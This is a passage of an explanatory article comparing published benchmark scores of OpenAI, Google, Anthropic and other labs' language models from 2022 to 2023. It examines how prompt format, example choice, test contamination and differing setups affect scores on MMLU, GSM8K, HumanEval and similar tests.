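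Two models are very little evidence for a general claim, especially when they differ from the rest in many other ways. Text-davinci-002 had a newer base model than GPT-3, and the Stanford researchers could not tell how much that mattered. They had asked OpenAI how it trained the model and when it was released, but received no formal confirmation. They classed code-davinci-002 as a version of GPT-3 trained further on code, but it later turned out to be the base model of text-davinci-002. The highest GSM8K score in the study therefore came from a model with no instruction tuning, and the tuned model built on it scored 17 points lower.

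OpenAI's smaller models are a better test of whether tuning was the main cause of the ranking, because HELM included both tuned and untuned versions. If it were, each tuned model should rank well above its untuned counterpart. The table shows where these models ranked by accuracy win rate, from 1 (best) to 28.

| Untuned model | Parameters | Place | Tuned counterpart | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
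| curie | 6.7 billion | 17 | text-curie-001 | 15 |
| babbage | 1.3 billion | 25 | text-babbage-001 | 20 |
| ada | 350 million | 26 | text-ada-001 | 27 |

Tuning moved one model up five places and another up two, while the smallest fell by one. Rank is a crude measure, and larger models may gain more from tuning than small ones. Still, judging by these results, tuning doesn't seem able to lift a model from the middle of the table to the top. But the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was already in seventh place, so text-davinci-002 had only six places to climb. Its rise in rank needs less explanation than its huge margin in mathematics and reasoning.

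The Cohere model is a useful comparison for Anthropic's because the two were almost exactly the same size. Anthropic's came third and Cohere's fifth. Cohere has not disclosed how it trained its model, but Liang and colleagues did not count it as instruction-tuned. The two-place difference suggests that Anthropic's work with human feedback helped only modestly, at least on tests like these.

The model T0++ also fits the theory poorly. Its makers had instruction-tuned it with T0-style data rather than human ratings, and it came 22nd. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because T0++ had just 11 billion parameters and was designed to work without examples in the prompt.

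Instruction tuning did clearly help with multiple-choice exams. A researcher can put such a question to a model in two ways. In the *joint* format, the prompt contains the question and all the options, labeled A to D, and the model has to produce a letter. In the *separate* format, the researcher appends each option to the question separately and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability. A variant of the separate format corrects for options that are probable regardless of the question.

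Liang and colleagues tried all three methods on Anthropic's model and five untuned models. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the results for Anthropic's model and OPT were as follows.

| Format | Anthropic's 52B model | OPT (175B) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 69.6 | 30.9 |
| Separate | 44.4 | 44.6 |
| Separate, with correction | 55.8 | 58.6 |

The models were level with the separate format, but with the joint format Anthropic's was almost 39 points ahead and OPT scored close to chance. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, the joint format also produced the best results for Anthropic's model and the worst for most of the others. OPT could evidently tell which answers were plausible but had trouble giving the matching letter.

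HELM used the joint format by default, which favored Anthropic's model over the untuned ones. The format probably favored text-davinci-002 too, but HELM left OpenAI's models out of this experiment because of the cost. So part of the gap between these two models and the rest comes from skill at following an exam's format, which is useful in a model meant to follow instructions but is different from knowing more science.

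The format does not explain OpenAI's lead over Anthropic. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, Liang and colleagues tested Anthropic's model in the format that suited it best, and it still scored 7 and 26 points below OpenAI's, respectively.

### What HELM could not test

HELM contains almost no information about Google. The researchers tested two of its models, T5 and UL2, which had 11 billion and 20 billion parameters and finished 23rd and 21st. Both were free to download and much weaker than Google's best. Google helped to fund the study, but Liang and colleagues had no access to its PaLM and LaMDA or to DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They expected PaLM and Gopher to be "quite accurate", but the only scores for PaLM came from Google. Text-davinci-002 was therefore the best of the models that Stanford could test, but it may not have been the best in existence.

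Some models may also have been trained on the test questions. Liang and colleagues collected the evidence of this they could find. They list weak evidence of leaks for text-davinci-002 on six of the core tests, including HellaSwag and both versions of NaturalQuestions, and none for Anthropic's model or TNLG v2 on any core test. This difference doesn't establish that leaks helped OpenAI, because the evidence against text-davinci-002 comes from OpenAI's own search for leaks, which it reported in its GPT-3 paper. A lab that published no such search would have no leaks listed.

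OpenAI did not have a wide lead over both rivals on any of the six tests. The list has nothing on GSM8K, TruthfulQA or MMLU, but that is not very reassuring for models whose training data is secret. OpenAI's researchers created GSM8K, along with about 7,500 practice problems for training. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI trained code-davinci-002 on those or similar problems, which would have given the model an advantage over its rivals even if it was never trained on the test questions.

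### How much the test setup changed the scores

The format could affect a score more than the choice of model. On HellaSwag, Meta's OPT scored 79.1% in the separate format, which would put it within three points of text-davinci-002. In the joint format it scored 30.2%, barely better than guessing. Meta could therefore seem to have caught up or to be years behind, depending on which score a reader saw.

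The examples in the prompt could matter nearly as much. On a version of NaturalQuestions in which the model gets a passage containing the answer, GPT-3 scored 37.6, 61.1 and 63.6 with three different sets of five examples. This was an extreme case, as the typical difference between the best and worst sets was less than three points for 24 of the 28 models. Changes of wording also affected models unevenly. On the same test, Anthropic's model scored 67.3% with a prompt that cut the score of another large model, BLOOM, from around 60% to 8.5%.

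Liang and colleagues gave every model the same prompts because they thought that a good model should cope with ordinary requests. But a prompt that suits one model can severely hurt another's performance. Giving each model its own best prompt would also be fair, in a different sense, and on OpenBookQA it would reduce Anthropic's lead over OPT from 39 points to 11. Identical prompts are reasonable for judging products, but less reasonable for judging what a lab's model could do with skilled prompting.

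Zheng and colleagues later also tested text-davinci-002 for *GPT-Fathom*, so its scores offer a check on how much results vary between studies. Both groups gave the model worked solutions to imitate on GSM8K.

| Model and test | HELM | GPT-Fathom |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 on GSM8K | 35.0 | 47.3 |
| code-davinci-002 on GSM8K | 52.1 | 60.2 |
| text-davinci-002 on MMLU | 57.0 | 62.1 |

Text-davinci-002 gained 12 points on GSM8K from the change of setup alone. The number of examples in the prompt could have contributed, with five in HELM's standard prompt and eight in *GPT-Fathom*'s, as could the different rules the two groups used to extract the final answer from the model's text. Both studies put code-davinci-002 ahead of text-davinci-002, by 17 points in HELM and 13 in *GPT-Fathom*, so the order of the two models is much more reliable than either one's score.

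OpenAI's lead over Anthropic on GSM8K holds despite this uncertainty. It was at least 19 points under a single setup, and a different setup would erase it only by helping Anthropic's model far more than OpenAI's. Comparisons between scores from different papers are much less reliable. If a rival lab reported 41% on GSM8K in its own paper, its model would appear 6 points ahead of text-davinci-002 using HELM's score for that model, but 6 points behind using the score in *GPT-Fathom*.

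## What Google's own papers show about models it did not release in 2022

HELM left out Google's strongest language models because nobody outside Google could use them. The evidence on those models comes from papers by Google and DeepMind, some of which also tested OpenAI's models. In these papers, Google's PaLM scored roughly the same as code-davinci-002, the base model of GPT-3.5, on exams and everyday reasoning, but OpenAI had a clear lead in programming. The papers contain almost no evidence on which lab had the better assistant.

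### Exam scores

The table lists 5-shot MMLU scores by the month each model or its paper came out. Google and DeepMind measured their own models, and the scores for OpenAI's models come from *GPT-Fathom*.

| Model | Lab | Public date | Instruction-tuned | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | No | 60.0 |
| text-davinci-001 | OpenAI | January 2022 | Yes | 46.7 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | No | 67.6 |
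| code-davinci-002 | OpenAI | March 2022 | No | 69.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | OpenAI | March 2022 | Yes | 62.1 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | No | 69.3 |
| U-PaLM | Google | October 2022 | No | 70.7 |
| Flan-PaLM | Google | October 2022 | Yes | 75.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | OpenAI | November 2022 | Yes | 63.7 |

PaLM and code-davinci-002 are practically tied. The comparison doesn't depend on *GPT-Fathom*, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also gives GPT-3.5 a score of 70.0%. OpenAI did not name the version it tested, but it was probably code-davinci-002, since the score is so close to that model's score in *GPT-Fathom* and OpenAI used the base version of GPT-4 in the same comparison. U-PaLM still scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had no reason to understate its own model's score.

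DeepMind had good exam results before OpenAI's jump in scores reached customers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Gopher, the subject of *Scaling Language Models* (2021), scored 13 points more than text-davinci-001, which became OpenAI's default model a month later. Chinchilla then improved on Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, but DeepMind trained it on about four times as much text, so training took about the same amount of computation. DeepMind had concluded from more than 400 trial runs that labs were making their models too big and training them on too little text. According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), 73 forecasters had expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4%. Chinchilla scored four points higher than that 15 months before the forecast date.

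Google made U-PaLM by training PaLM for about five more days, partly on filling in missing stretches of text, as Tay, Wei and colleagues describe in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022). Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned PaLM, scored 75.2% on MMLU, well above any of OpenAI's tuned models that year. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because Google tuned Flan-PaLM largely on existing language tests rewritten as instructions, which helps prepare a model for tests like MMLU, while OpenAI tuned its models on customers' requests and lost several points on MMLU in the process. OpenAI listed Flan-PaLM's score among results that could include tuning for a particular test. The score also depends on the setup. *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023), a collection of results on reasoning tests, gives Flan-PaLM 70.9% and text-davinci-003 64.6%, which reduces Google's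 lead from about eleven points to about six.

### Reasoning tests with the same prompts

One of OpenAI's widest leads in HELM was on GSM8K, and most of it disappears once PaLM is included.

The best comparison comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), the Google researchers who introduced chain-of-thought prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they gave PaLM and OpenAI's models the same solved examples, with the reasoning written out, and took each model's single most likely answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ten tests.

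| Test | What the model has to do | PaLM | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school mathematics problems | 56.9 | 63.1 | 46.9 |
| SVAMP | Solve word problems with varied structures | 79.0 | 76.4 | 68.9 |
| ASDiv | Solve a wide mix of word problems | 73.9 | 80.4 | 71.3 |
| AQuA | Answer multiple-choice algebra questions | 35.8 | 45.3 | 35.8 |
| MAWPS | Solve mostly short word problems | 93.3 | 92.6 | 87.1 |
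| CommonsenseQA | Answer questions about everyday life | 79.9 | 77.9 | 73.5 |
| StrategyQA | Answer yes-or-no questions that take several steps | 77.8 | 73.2 | 65.4 |
| Date Understanding | Work out a date from a description | 65.3 | 64.8 | 52.1 |
| Sports Understanding | Judge whether a sentence about sports is plausible | 95.4 | 98.5 | 82.4 |
| SayCan | Plan a robot's actions | 91.7 | 88.3 | 87.5 |

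PaLM beat text-davinci-002, which came first in HELM, on nine of these ten tests and tied with it on the tenth. PaLM also beat code-davinci-002 on six tests, but it lost the other four by larger margins, so code-davinci-002 has a slightly higher average, 76.1 to 74.9.

PaLM would probably have done well on GSM8K in HELM too. Both OpenAI models scored 11 or 12 points lower in HELM than they did with Wei and colleagues' prompts. If PaLM's score had dropped by as much, it would have solved about 45% of the problems, more than text-davinci-002's 35% and nearly three times as many as the best model from any other lab. This is only a rough guess, because a change of prompt can affect two models differently.

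Other papers give similar scores for PaLM on GSM8K. Tay and colleagues got 54.9% for PaLM and 58.5% for U-PaLM. OpenAI reported 57.1% for GPT-3.5, which is below U-PaLM's score and almost the same as PaLM's in Wei and colleagues' test. A third way to run the test is to have a model write many solutions and take the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) reports that this raised code-davinci-002's score from about 60% to 78.0% and PaLM's to 74.4%. OpenAI's base model was therefore probably a few points better at these problems. Training on GSM8K's practice problems may have helped it, since OpenAI later disclosed including some of them in GPT-4's training data.

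These gaps are much smaller than the effect of the prompt. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) reports that PaLM solved 12.5% of GSM8K problems with no examples and no request for reasoning, and 43.0% when the prompt asked it to reason, still without examples. It reached 56.9% with examples and 74.4% with examples and voting. PaLM's 12.5% is more than 65 points below code-davinci-002's best score, but nearly all of that gap is due to the method.

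Even when models get the same prompts, the choice of examples affects their scores. When Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA solved examples by three different writers, its GSM8K score ranged from 14.3% to 17.6%, and a deliberately terse version by one of the three lowered it to 11.1%. The full range, from 11.1% to 17.6%, is as wide as the gap between PaLM and code-davinci-002. All three writers worked at Google and may have written in a style that suited Google's models, but they had not tuned the examples to raise scores, and OpenAI's model still scored higher than PaLM on GSM8K.

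### Where OpenAI was ahead, and where Google caught up

OpenAI's clearest lead was in programming. On HumanEval, PaLM wrote a correct program on the first try for 26.2% of the problems, while Fu and colleagues list code-davinci-002 at 47.0% and OpenAI reports 48.1% for GPT-3.5. The size of the lead depends on the setup, since code-davinci-002 scored only about half as high in *GPT-Fathom*. But a large lead would be expected, because code-davinci-002 came from OpenAI's line of models for writing software, while PaLM was a general model with some code in its training data.

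OpenAI also led on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 kinds of difficult language and logic problems. Fu and colleagues list code-davinci-002 at 73.7% and PaLM at 62.0%. The gap between the tuned models is smaller, with text-davinci-003 at 70.7%, text-davinci-002 at 67.2% and Flan-PaLM at 66.3%.

The lead can look much larger than 12 points, because Tay and colleagues give PaLM a score of only 44.8% on the same test. They may have reported a *normalized* score, which sets guessing at zero:

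normalized score = 100 × (score − chance) ÷ (100 − chance)

If guessing gets 31.2% right on average, a plain score of 62.0 becomes a normalized score of 44.8. That guessing rate is plausible for a test with many yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but Tay and colleagues do not say whether they normalized. In their results, U-PaLM improved on PaLM, scoring 49.6%. Comparing the 44.8 with a score of 73.7% from another paper would suggest that OpenAI had a 29-point lead, which may not exist.

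Even the 12-point lead may be unreliable, because some of the test problems may have been in code-davinci-002's training data. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, the larger collection these problems come from, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, so it left BIG-bench out of its GPT-4 report. Outsiders can't check whether the same thing happened with code-davinci-002.

OpenAI was ahead of PaLM in harder mathematics but soon fell behind a specialized version of it. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific papers and on web pages that contained mathematics. It also reports results for an OpenAI model tested under the same conditions and labeled "davinci-002", which Fu and colleagues took to be code-davinci-002.

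| Test | PaLM | OpenAI's model | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 8.8 | 19.1 | 33.6 |
| Undergraduate science and mathematics problems | 7.1 | 14.8 | 17.6 |

OpenAI's model solved twice as many of these competition problems as PaLM, but in June 2022, three months after that model's release, Google published results for Minerva, which solved far more. Google made Minerva by training PaLM on another 26 billion tokens, or pieces of words, about 3% of the 780 billion that PaLM had already learned from. A lab with a strong base model and the right data can evidently be far behind on one skill without being years behind. But the specialization made Minerva worse on StrategyQA, where it scored 61.9% in Tay and colleagues' tests, compared with 76.4% for PaLM.

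### How far to trust Google's figures

Google's researchers chose the tests, wrote the prompts and ran the models, and nobody outside Google could repeat their work. Fu and colleagues had no access to PaLM, so they had to copy its scores from papers, and their table mixes results from different setups. Wei and colleagues found code-davinci-002 six points ahead of PaLM on GSM8K. The table shows a gap of almost 10 points because it combines Wei and colleagues' score for PaLM with a higher score for code-davinci-002 from another source.

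Still, Google's papers include many results that are favorable to OpenAI. Google had no need to report that PaLM scored lower than OpenAI's models on GSM8K or did half as well as they did on competition mathematics. OpenAI also accepted Google's figures when it chose the best results to compare with GPT-4's. Its table also lists GPT-3.5, so it shows how OpenAI's 2022 models compared with Google's. The table includes only scores that Google's models got without tuning for the particular test.

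| Test | GPT-3.5 | Google's best listed model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.0 (5-shot) | 70.7 (U-PaLM, 5-shot) |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 81.6 (5-shot) | 85.1 (PaLM, 5-shot) |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 64.1 (3-shot) | 70.8 (PaLM, 1-shot) |
| ARC (grade-school science) | 85.2 (25-shot) | 85.2 (PaLM, 8-shot) |
| GSM8K | 57.1 (5-shot) | 58.8 (Minerva, 8-shot) |
| HumanEval | 48.1 (no examples) | 26.2 (PaLM, no examples) |

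By OpenAI's own account, Google's models were ahead on four of these six tests, tied on one and far behind on programming. Some of the setups differed, but not always in Google's favor. PaLM outscored GPT-3.5 on DROP with fewer examples.

A more serious problem is that this compares models Google had built with models OpenAI had released. OpenAI published nothing in 2022 about GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Google's papers are good evidence against the claim that GPT-3.5 was far better than any other existing model, but they can't rule out that OpenAI had a much better unreleased model.

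Exam scores also don't show how well a model handles the open-ended writing and brainstorming that OpenAI's customers mostly asked for. PaLM was a base model, so it might not have done what a user asked without examples in the prompt. Google's closest counterparts to ChatGPT were LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow.

### How Google assessed its chat systems

LaMDA's largest version had 137 billion parameters. Google asked crowdworkers whether each of its replies made sense, was specific to the conversation and was interesting. They judged 92.3% of the replies sensible, but a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and everything else with "Ok" gets 70% by the same measure. LaMDA could also use a search system, a calculator and a translator, and known sources supported 73.2% of its replies that made factual claims.

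Google compared LaMDA with less-tuned versions of the same model and with replies written by crowdworkers. It warned that the crowdworkers might be a weak baseline, since they had little training and no incentive to write good replies. These comparisons show that Google's tuning worked, but not how LaMDA would have done against text-davinci-002. They also covered qualities such as being interesting in conversation, which is a different skill from drafting a letter or fixing a program.

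LaMDA was much weaker than OpenAI's models at mathematics. In Wei and colleagues' tests, it solved 14.3% of the GSM8K problems, against 46.9% for text-davinci-002 and 56.9% for PaLM. On SayCan, a robot-planning test, it scored 46.6%, while the other two scored above 87%. So OpenAI had a large lead over LaMDA, the model that Google was demonstrating to the public and later used in a smaller form for Bard, but Google already had a far better model in PaLM.

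Sparrow was closer to ChatGPT in method. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) started from Chinchilla and used RLHF. They trained one model to predict which replies people would prefer and another to predict whether a reply broke any of 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to have feelings. Sparrow could search Google and show the passage that supported its answer.

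Human raters preferred Sparrow's replies more often than those of two versions of Chinchilla that had a prompt showing good behavior but no further training. When Sparrow gave evidence, raters found the answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. Other participants tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule and succeeded in 8% of conversations. Some of the researchers checked the facts in 100 conversations and rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, but noted that anyone looking for errors could easily find them.

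DeepMind published this work in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. By then it had a base model within two points of code-davinci-002 on MMLU and had applied RLHF to it, so it had both of the main ingredients of ChatGPT. But Sparrow's preference test was about answering questions. Its 200 opening messages came from a collection of requests for explanations and from conversations in which people had asked for facts. Raters compared Sparrow with DeepMind's own models, not OpenAI's. Sparrow might have been far worse than ChatGPT at writing a poem, a business plan or a working program, or about as good.

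## Benchmark comparisons in 2023: GPT-4 against Claude, PaLM 2 and Gemini

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with scores far above those published for any other language model. Anthropic and Google then narrowed the gap, and by mid-2023 their models had matched GPT-3.5 on most tests. GPT-4 still led on most tests until the end of the year, by margins that varied widely by task.

### GPT-4's margin when it came out

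The table shows the scores OpenAI reported for GPT-4. It also shows GPT-4's lead, in points, over GPT-3.5 and over the best score from another lab's model that was not tuned for the test.

| Test | GPT-4 | Lead over GPT-3.5 | Lead over best rival | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4 | 16.4 | 15.7 | U-PaLM |
| HellaSwag | 95.3 | 9.8 | 11.1 | LLaMA |
| ARC | 96.3 | 11.1 | 11.1 | PaLM |
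| WinoGrande | 87.5 | 5.9 | 2.4 | PaLM |
| HumanEval | 67.0 | 18.9 | 40.8 | PaLM |
| DROP | 80.9 | 16.8 | 10.1 | PaLM |
| GSM8K | 92.0 | 34.9 | 33.2 | Minerva |

GPT-4 got 13.6% of the MMLU questions wrong, compared with 30.0% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also machine-translated the test into other languages. In 24 of the 26 languages it tried, GPT-4 scored higher than the best earlier models had in English.

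Six of the seven rival scores in this table belong to PaLM or to models that Google had built from it in 2022, and the other belongs to LLaMA, a model from Meta. Claude, which came out on the same day as GPT-4, is missing. So the table shows how far GPT-4 was ahead of work that other labs had already published, some of it eleven months earlier.

Training for a particular test also made a large difference. OpenAI listed a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla that scored 87.3% on GSM8K, with extra training on grade-school mathematics and a second model to pick the best of its answers. This cuts GPT-4's lead from 33 points to less than 5. Neither comparison is quite fair, since GPT-4 had some of GSM8K's practice problems in its training data but was not a mathematics specialist. On DROP, a specialized system beat GPT-4 with a score of 88.4.

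GPT-4's most famous results came from exams written for people. On a simulated bar exam, it scored 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the bottom 10%. The improvement was uneven. Both models got 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exams in English language and English literature, and both were in the bottom 5% of competitors on the programming site Codeforces. OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model did as well as the RLHF version on multiple-choice exam questions, so the base model again accounts for most of the gain in exam scores.

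People noticed the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 less than the exam scores might suggest. OpenAI showed labelers both models' answers to 5,214 prompts from its users and asked which answer the user would have wanted. The labelers, who were not told which model had written which, chose GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time. OpenAI said that the two models could be hard to tell apart in casual conversation, and that GPT-4's advantage appeared once a task was complex enough.

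### PaLM 2 in May 2023

Google published PaLM 2 two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Google reported that the largest version, PaLM 2-L, scored 78.3% on MMLU and 80.7% on GSM8K, which cut GPT-4's lead over the best published rival to about 8 points on MMLU and 11 on GSM8K. An instruction-tuned version scored 81.2% on MMLU, according to *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (Dahlgren, 2024), a policy brief that lists developers' self-reported scores.

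Zheng and colleagues compared PaLM 2-L with OpenAI's models in *GPT-Fathom*. They ran the OpenAI models themselves but copied PaLM 2-L's scores from Google's paper, because developers did not yet have access to the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the chat model that OpenAI had sold to developers since March 2023. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in June, and the table includes both versions of GPT-4.

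| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo (June) | PaLM 2-L | GPT-4 (March) | GPT-4 (June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4 | 78.3 | 83.7 | 81.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 68.1 | 78.1 | 84.9 | 84.6 |
| WinoGrande | 55.3 | 83.0 | 86.7 | 87.1 |
| GSM8K | 76.3 | 80.7 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| MATH | 20.4 | 34.3 | 38.6 | 35.7 |
| DROP | 53.4 | 85.0 | 78.9 | 74.4 |
| ARC (harder questions) | 81.7 | 69.2 | 94.9 | 94.6 |
| MGSM (grade-school mathematics in ten languages) | 53.7 | 72.2 | 82.2 | 68.7 |
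| TyDi QA (factual questions in eleven languages) | 25.1 | 40.3 | 31.3 | 31.2 |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that PaLM 2-L clearly beat GPT-3.5 Turbo at reasoning and mathematics but trailed GPT-4 in every category except multilingual tasks. Both findings are based on the June versions, and the results differ in two places with the March versions.

In mathematics, the March version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 78.2% on GSM8K and 33.4% on MATH, only 2.5 points and 1 point behind PaLM 2-L. Most of PaLM 2-L's lead on MATH appeared when OpenAI's update made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse. Similarly, PaLM 2-L beat the June version of GPT-4 by 3.5 points on MGSM but was 10 points behind the March version. Its leads on TyDi QA and in reasoning don't depend on which version is compared, because it was far ahead of both versions of GPT-4 on TyDi QA and both versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on BIG-Bench Hard and WinoGrande.

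The ARC scores are doubtful as a measure of ability. PaLM 2-L was 11 points ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, which includes professional exams, but 12 points behind it on ARC, which tests grade-school science. Zheng and colleagues tested OpenAI's models in the joint format, which shows the model all the answer options together. If Google used the separate format for PaLM 2-L, that difference alone could produce such a gap.

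### Claude 1.3 and Claude 2

Zheng and colleagues were on the waitlist for Claude 2's API when they ran their tests, so they took its scores from Anthropic as well. This time they matched Anthropic's method, giving OpenAI's models the same number of examples and asking for written reasoning on the same tests.

The table adds Claude 1.3, the last version of the first Claude. Dahlgren lists its MMLU score, and Anthropic gave its HumanEval score when announcing Claude 2. Its other scores come from Anthropic's *Model Card and Evaluations for Claude Models*. TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions. The OpenAI models are the June versions.

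| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 1.3 | Claude 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (5-shot, with reasoning) | 67.1 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 82.7 |
| TriviaQA (5-shot) | 80.6 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 92.7 |
| ARC, harder questions (5-shot) | 84.1 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 94.9 |
| GSM8K (no examples, with reasoning) | 60.2 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 83.9 |
| HumanEval (no examples) | 80.0 | 56.0 | 71.2 | 66.4 |

On the first three tests, Claude 1.3 scored between half and two thirds of the way from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and Claude 2 improved on it by at most 1.5 points. On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, Claude 2's score fell from its predecessor's 84.1% to 83.2%. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Fast Company Middle East that Claude 2 was "not a step function increase". It improved much more at programming, gaining 15 points on HumanEval. For most other purposes, Anthropic had reached Claude 2's level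 with Claude 1.3, which outsiders were already testing in May 2023.

Claude 2 leads GPT-4 on GSM8K only when the models get no solved examples. GPT-4 scored 92.1% when given eight. Anthropic's figures may also be slightly too high. Fu and colleagues tested Claude 1.3 and measured 81.8% on GSM8K and 74.8% on MMLU, each two or three points below Anthropic's reported scores. If Claude 2's scores were too high by the same amount, its lead on GSM8K would almost disappear and its deficit on MMLU would grow to about six points.

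The HumanEval row is weak evidence of which lab's models were better at programming. It puts GPT-3.5 Turbo 14 points ahead of GPT-4, which people who had used both would not have expected. The March version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 53.9%, and the June update raised that to 80.0%. When Zheng and colleagues tested the GPT-4 on ChatGPT's website in September, it scored 84.8%, far more than the version OpenAI sold to developers. Claude 2's score was between the two, and well below that of the website version.

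Fu and colleagues gave Claude and GPT-3.5 Turbo the same kind of prompts, with solved examples and written reasoning, so their own tests are the best evidence on whether Anthropic had matched GPT-3.5. The comparison also includes BIG-Bench Hard and C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese.

| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.3 | 74.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.9 | 81.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70.1 | 67.3 |
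| C-Eval | 54.4 | 54.2 |

Claude 1.3 scored about seven points higher on two of these benchmarks, three points lower on one and the same on the other. The lead on GSM8K is much smaller than the 25 points in the previous table, where GPT-3.5 Turbo was tested without examples. GPT-4 scored 68.7% on C-Eval in the same study, more than 14 points above Claude.

Even Anthropic's cheaper model was competitive with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In Anthropic's model card, Claude Instant 1.1 scored 73.4% on MMLU and 85.7% on ARC, both higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores in Zheng and colleagues' tests. Its 78.9% on TriviaQA was slightly lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo's score. Its successor scored 86.7% on GSM8K and 58.7% on HumanEval, according to Anthropic's *Releasing Claude Instant 1.2*.

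Anthropic and Google had therefore both matched GPT-3.5 by mid-2023 and surpassed it on exams. Anthropic's customers could use Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, but Google's best scores came from a version of PaLM 2 that was not available to developers. Either lab could have had a model that matched GPT-3.5 before it published these scores.

### All three labs under one setup

In December 2023 Stanford CRFM published HELM Lite, a smaller successor to HELM. It covered two versions of GPT-4, four of Claude and two of PaLM 2, along with GPT-3.5 and many models from other companies. All the models answered the same questions, so the comparison did not rely on scores from the labs' own papers. The ten tests included GSM8K, competition mathematics, medical licensing questions, legal reasoning and translation. To save money, the researchers used only five of MMLU's 57 subjects and a single set of examples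 for each test.

GPT-4 had the highest win rate, the same measure that HELM had used. PaLM 2 was competitive, in Stanford CRFM's judgment, and so were models from two much smaller companies, Writer and 01.AI. But GPT-4 did not win everywhere:

| Test | Best model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning | GPT-4 | OpenAI |
| Medical licensing questions | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI |
| NaturalQuestions, with a passage to read | PaLM 2 (the "bison" version) | Google |
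| NaturalQuestions, from memory | Llama 2 (70B) | Meta |
| Questions about stories | Yi (34B) | 01.AI |
| Translation into English | Palmyra X V3 | Writer |

Some of these results reflect the format of the answers more than their content. HELM Lite gives every model a few solved examples, and the model is supposed to continue the pattern. Base models such as Llama 2 do this naturally, but chat models such as GPT-4 and Claude tend to answer in full sentences, which the scoring software marks down.

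For short answers the score is often *F1*, which combines precision *P*, the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer, with recall *R*, the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Suppose the reference answer is "1889". A model that writes "1889" gets an F1 score of 1. "It opened in Paris in 1889" is also right, but only one of its six words matches, so its precision is 1/6, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 2/7, or about 0.29. Exact-match scoring would give it a score of 0.

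The researchers knew about this and added instructions around the examples for GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2, stating that it was "critical to follow the format". This helped but did not fully solve the problem. GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 from November 2023, ranked below the original because it was worse at following these instructions. Stanford CRFM defended the penalty on the grounds that a program reading the answers would need the right format, though a person would not.

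That is a reasonable rule for a developer choosing a model, but it makes HELM Lite a poor measure of what the models knew. When models answered NaturalQuestions from memory, Zheng and colleagues found GPT-4 almost 22 points ahead of Llama 2, which came first on that test in HELM Lite. GPT-4's first place overall is more convincing because the rule worked against chat models. The rule also worked against Claude, so a low rank for Claude would be weak evidence that Anthropic was behind.

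### Gemini Ultra's 90% on MMLU

On December 6, 2023, Google announced Gemini in three sizes, Ultra, Pro and Nano. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) reported that Ultra beat the best existing results on 30 of 32 tests and was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, with 90.0%. The estimate for human experts was 89.8%. Google's web page for the model showed the 90.0% beside 86.4% for GPT-4, and a footnote said that the prompting techniques were different.

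They were very different. OpenAI's 86.4% came from a 5-shot test in which GPT-4 answered each question once. Google's *Gemini* (2023) describes a longer procedure for Ultra:

1. The model answers the question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. If a large enough share of the 32 answers agree, the most common one counts. Google chose the required share using a separate set of questions.
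3. If too few agree, the model discards all 32 and gives the single answer it finds most probable, without any reasoning.

Suppose the required share is 60%. If 24 of the 32 answers (75%) are B, the model answers B. If 12 are B, 11 are C and 9 are D, the largest share is under 38%, so the model falls back on the answer it gives without step-by-step reasoning, which might be any of the four options.

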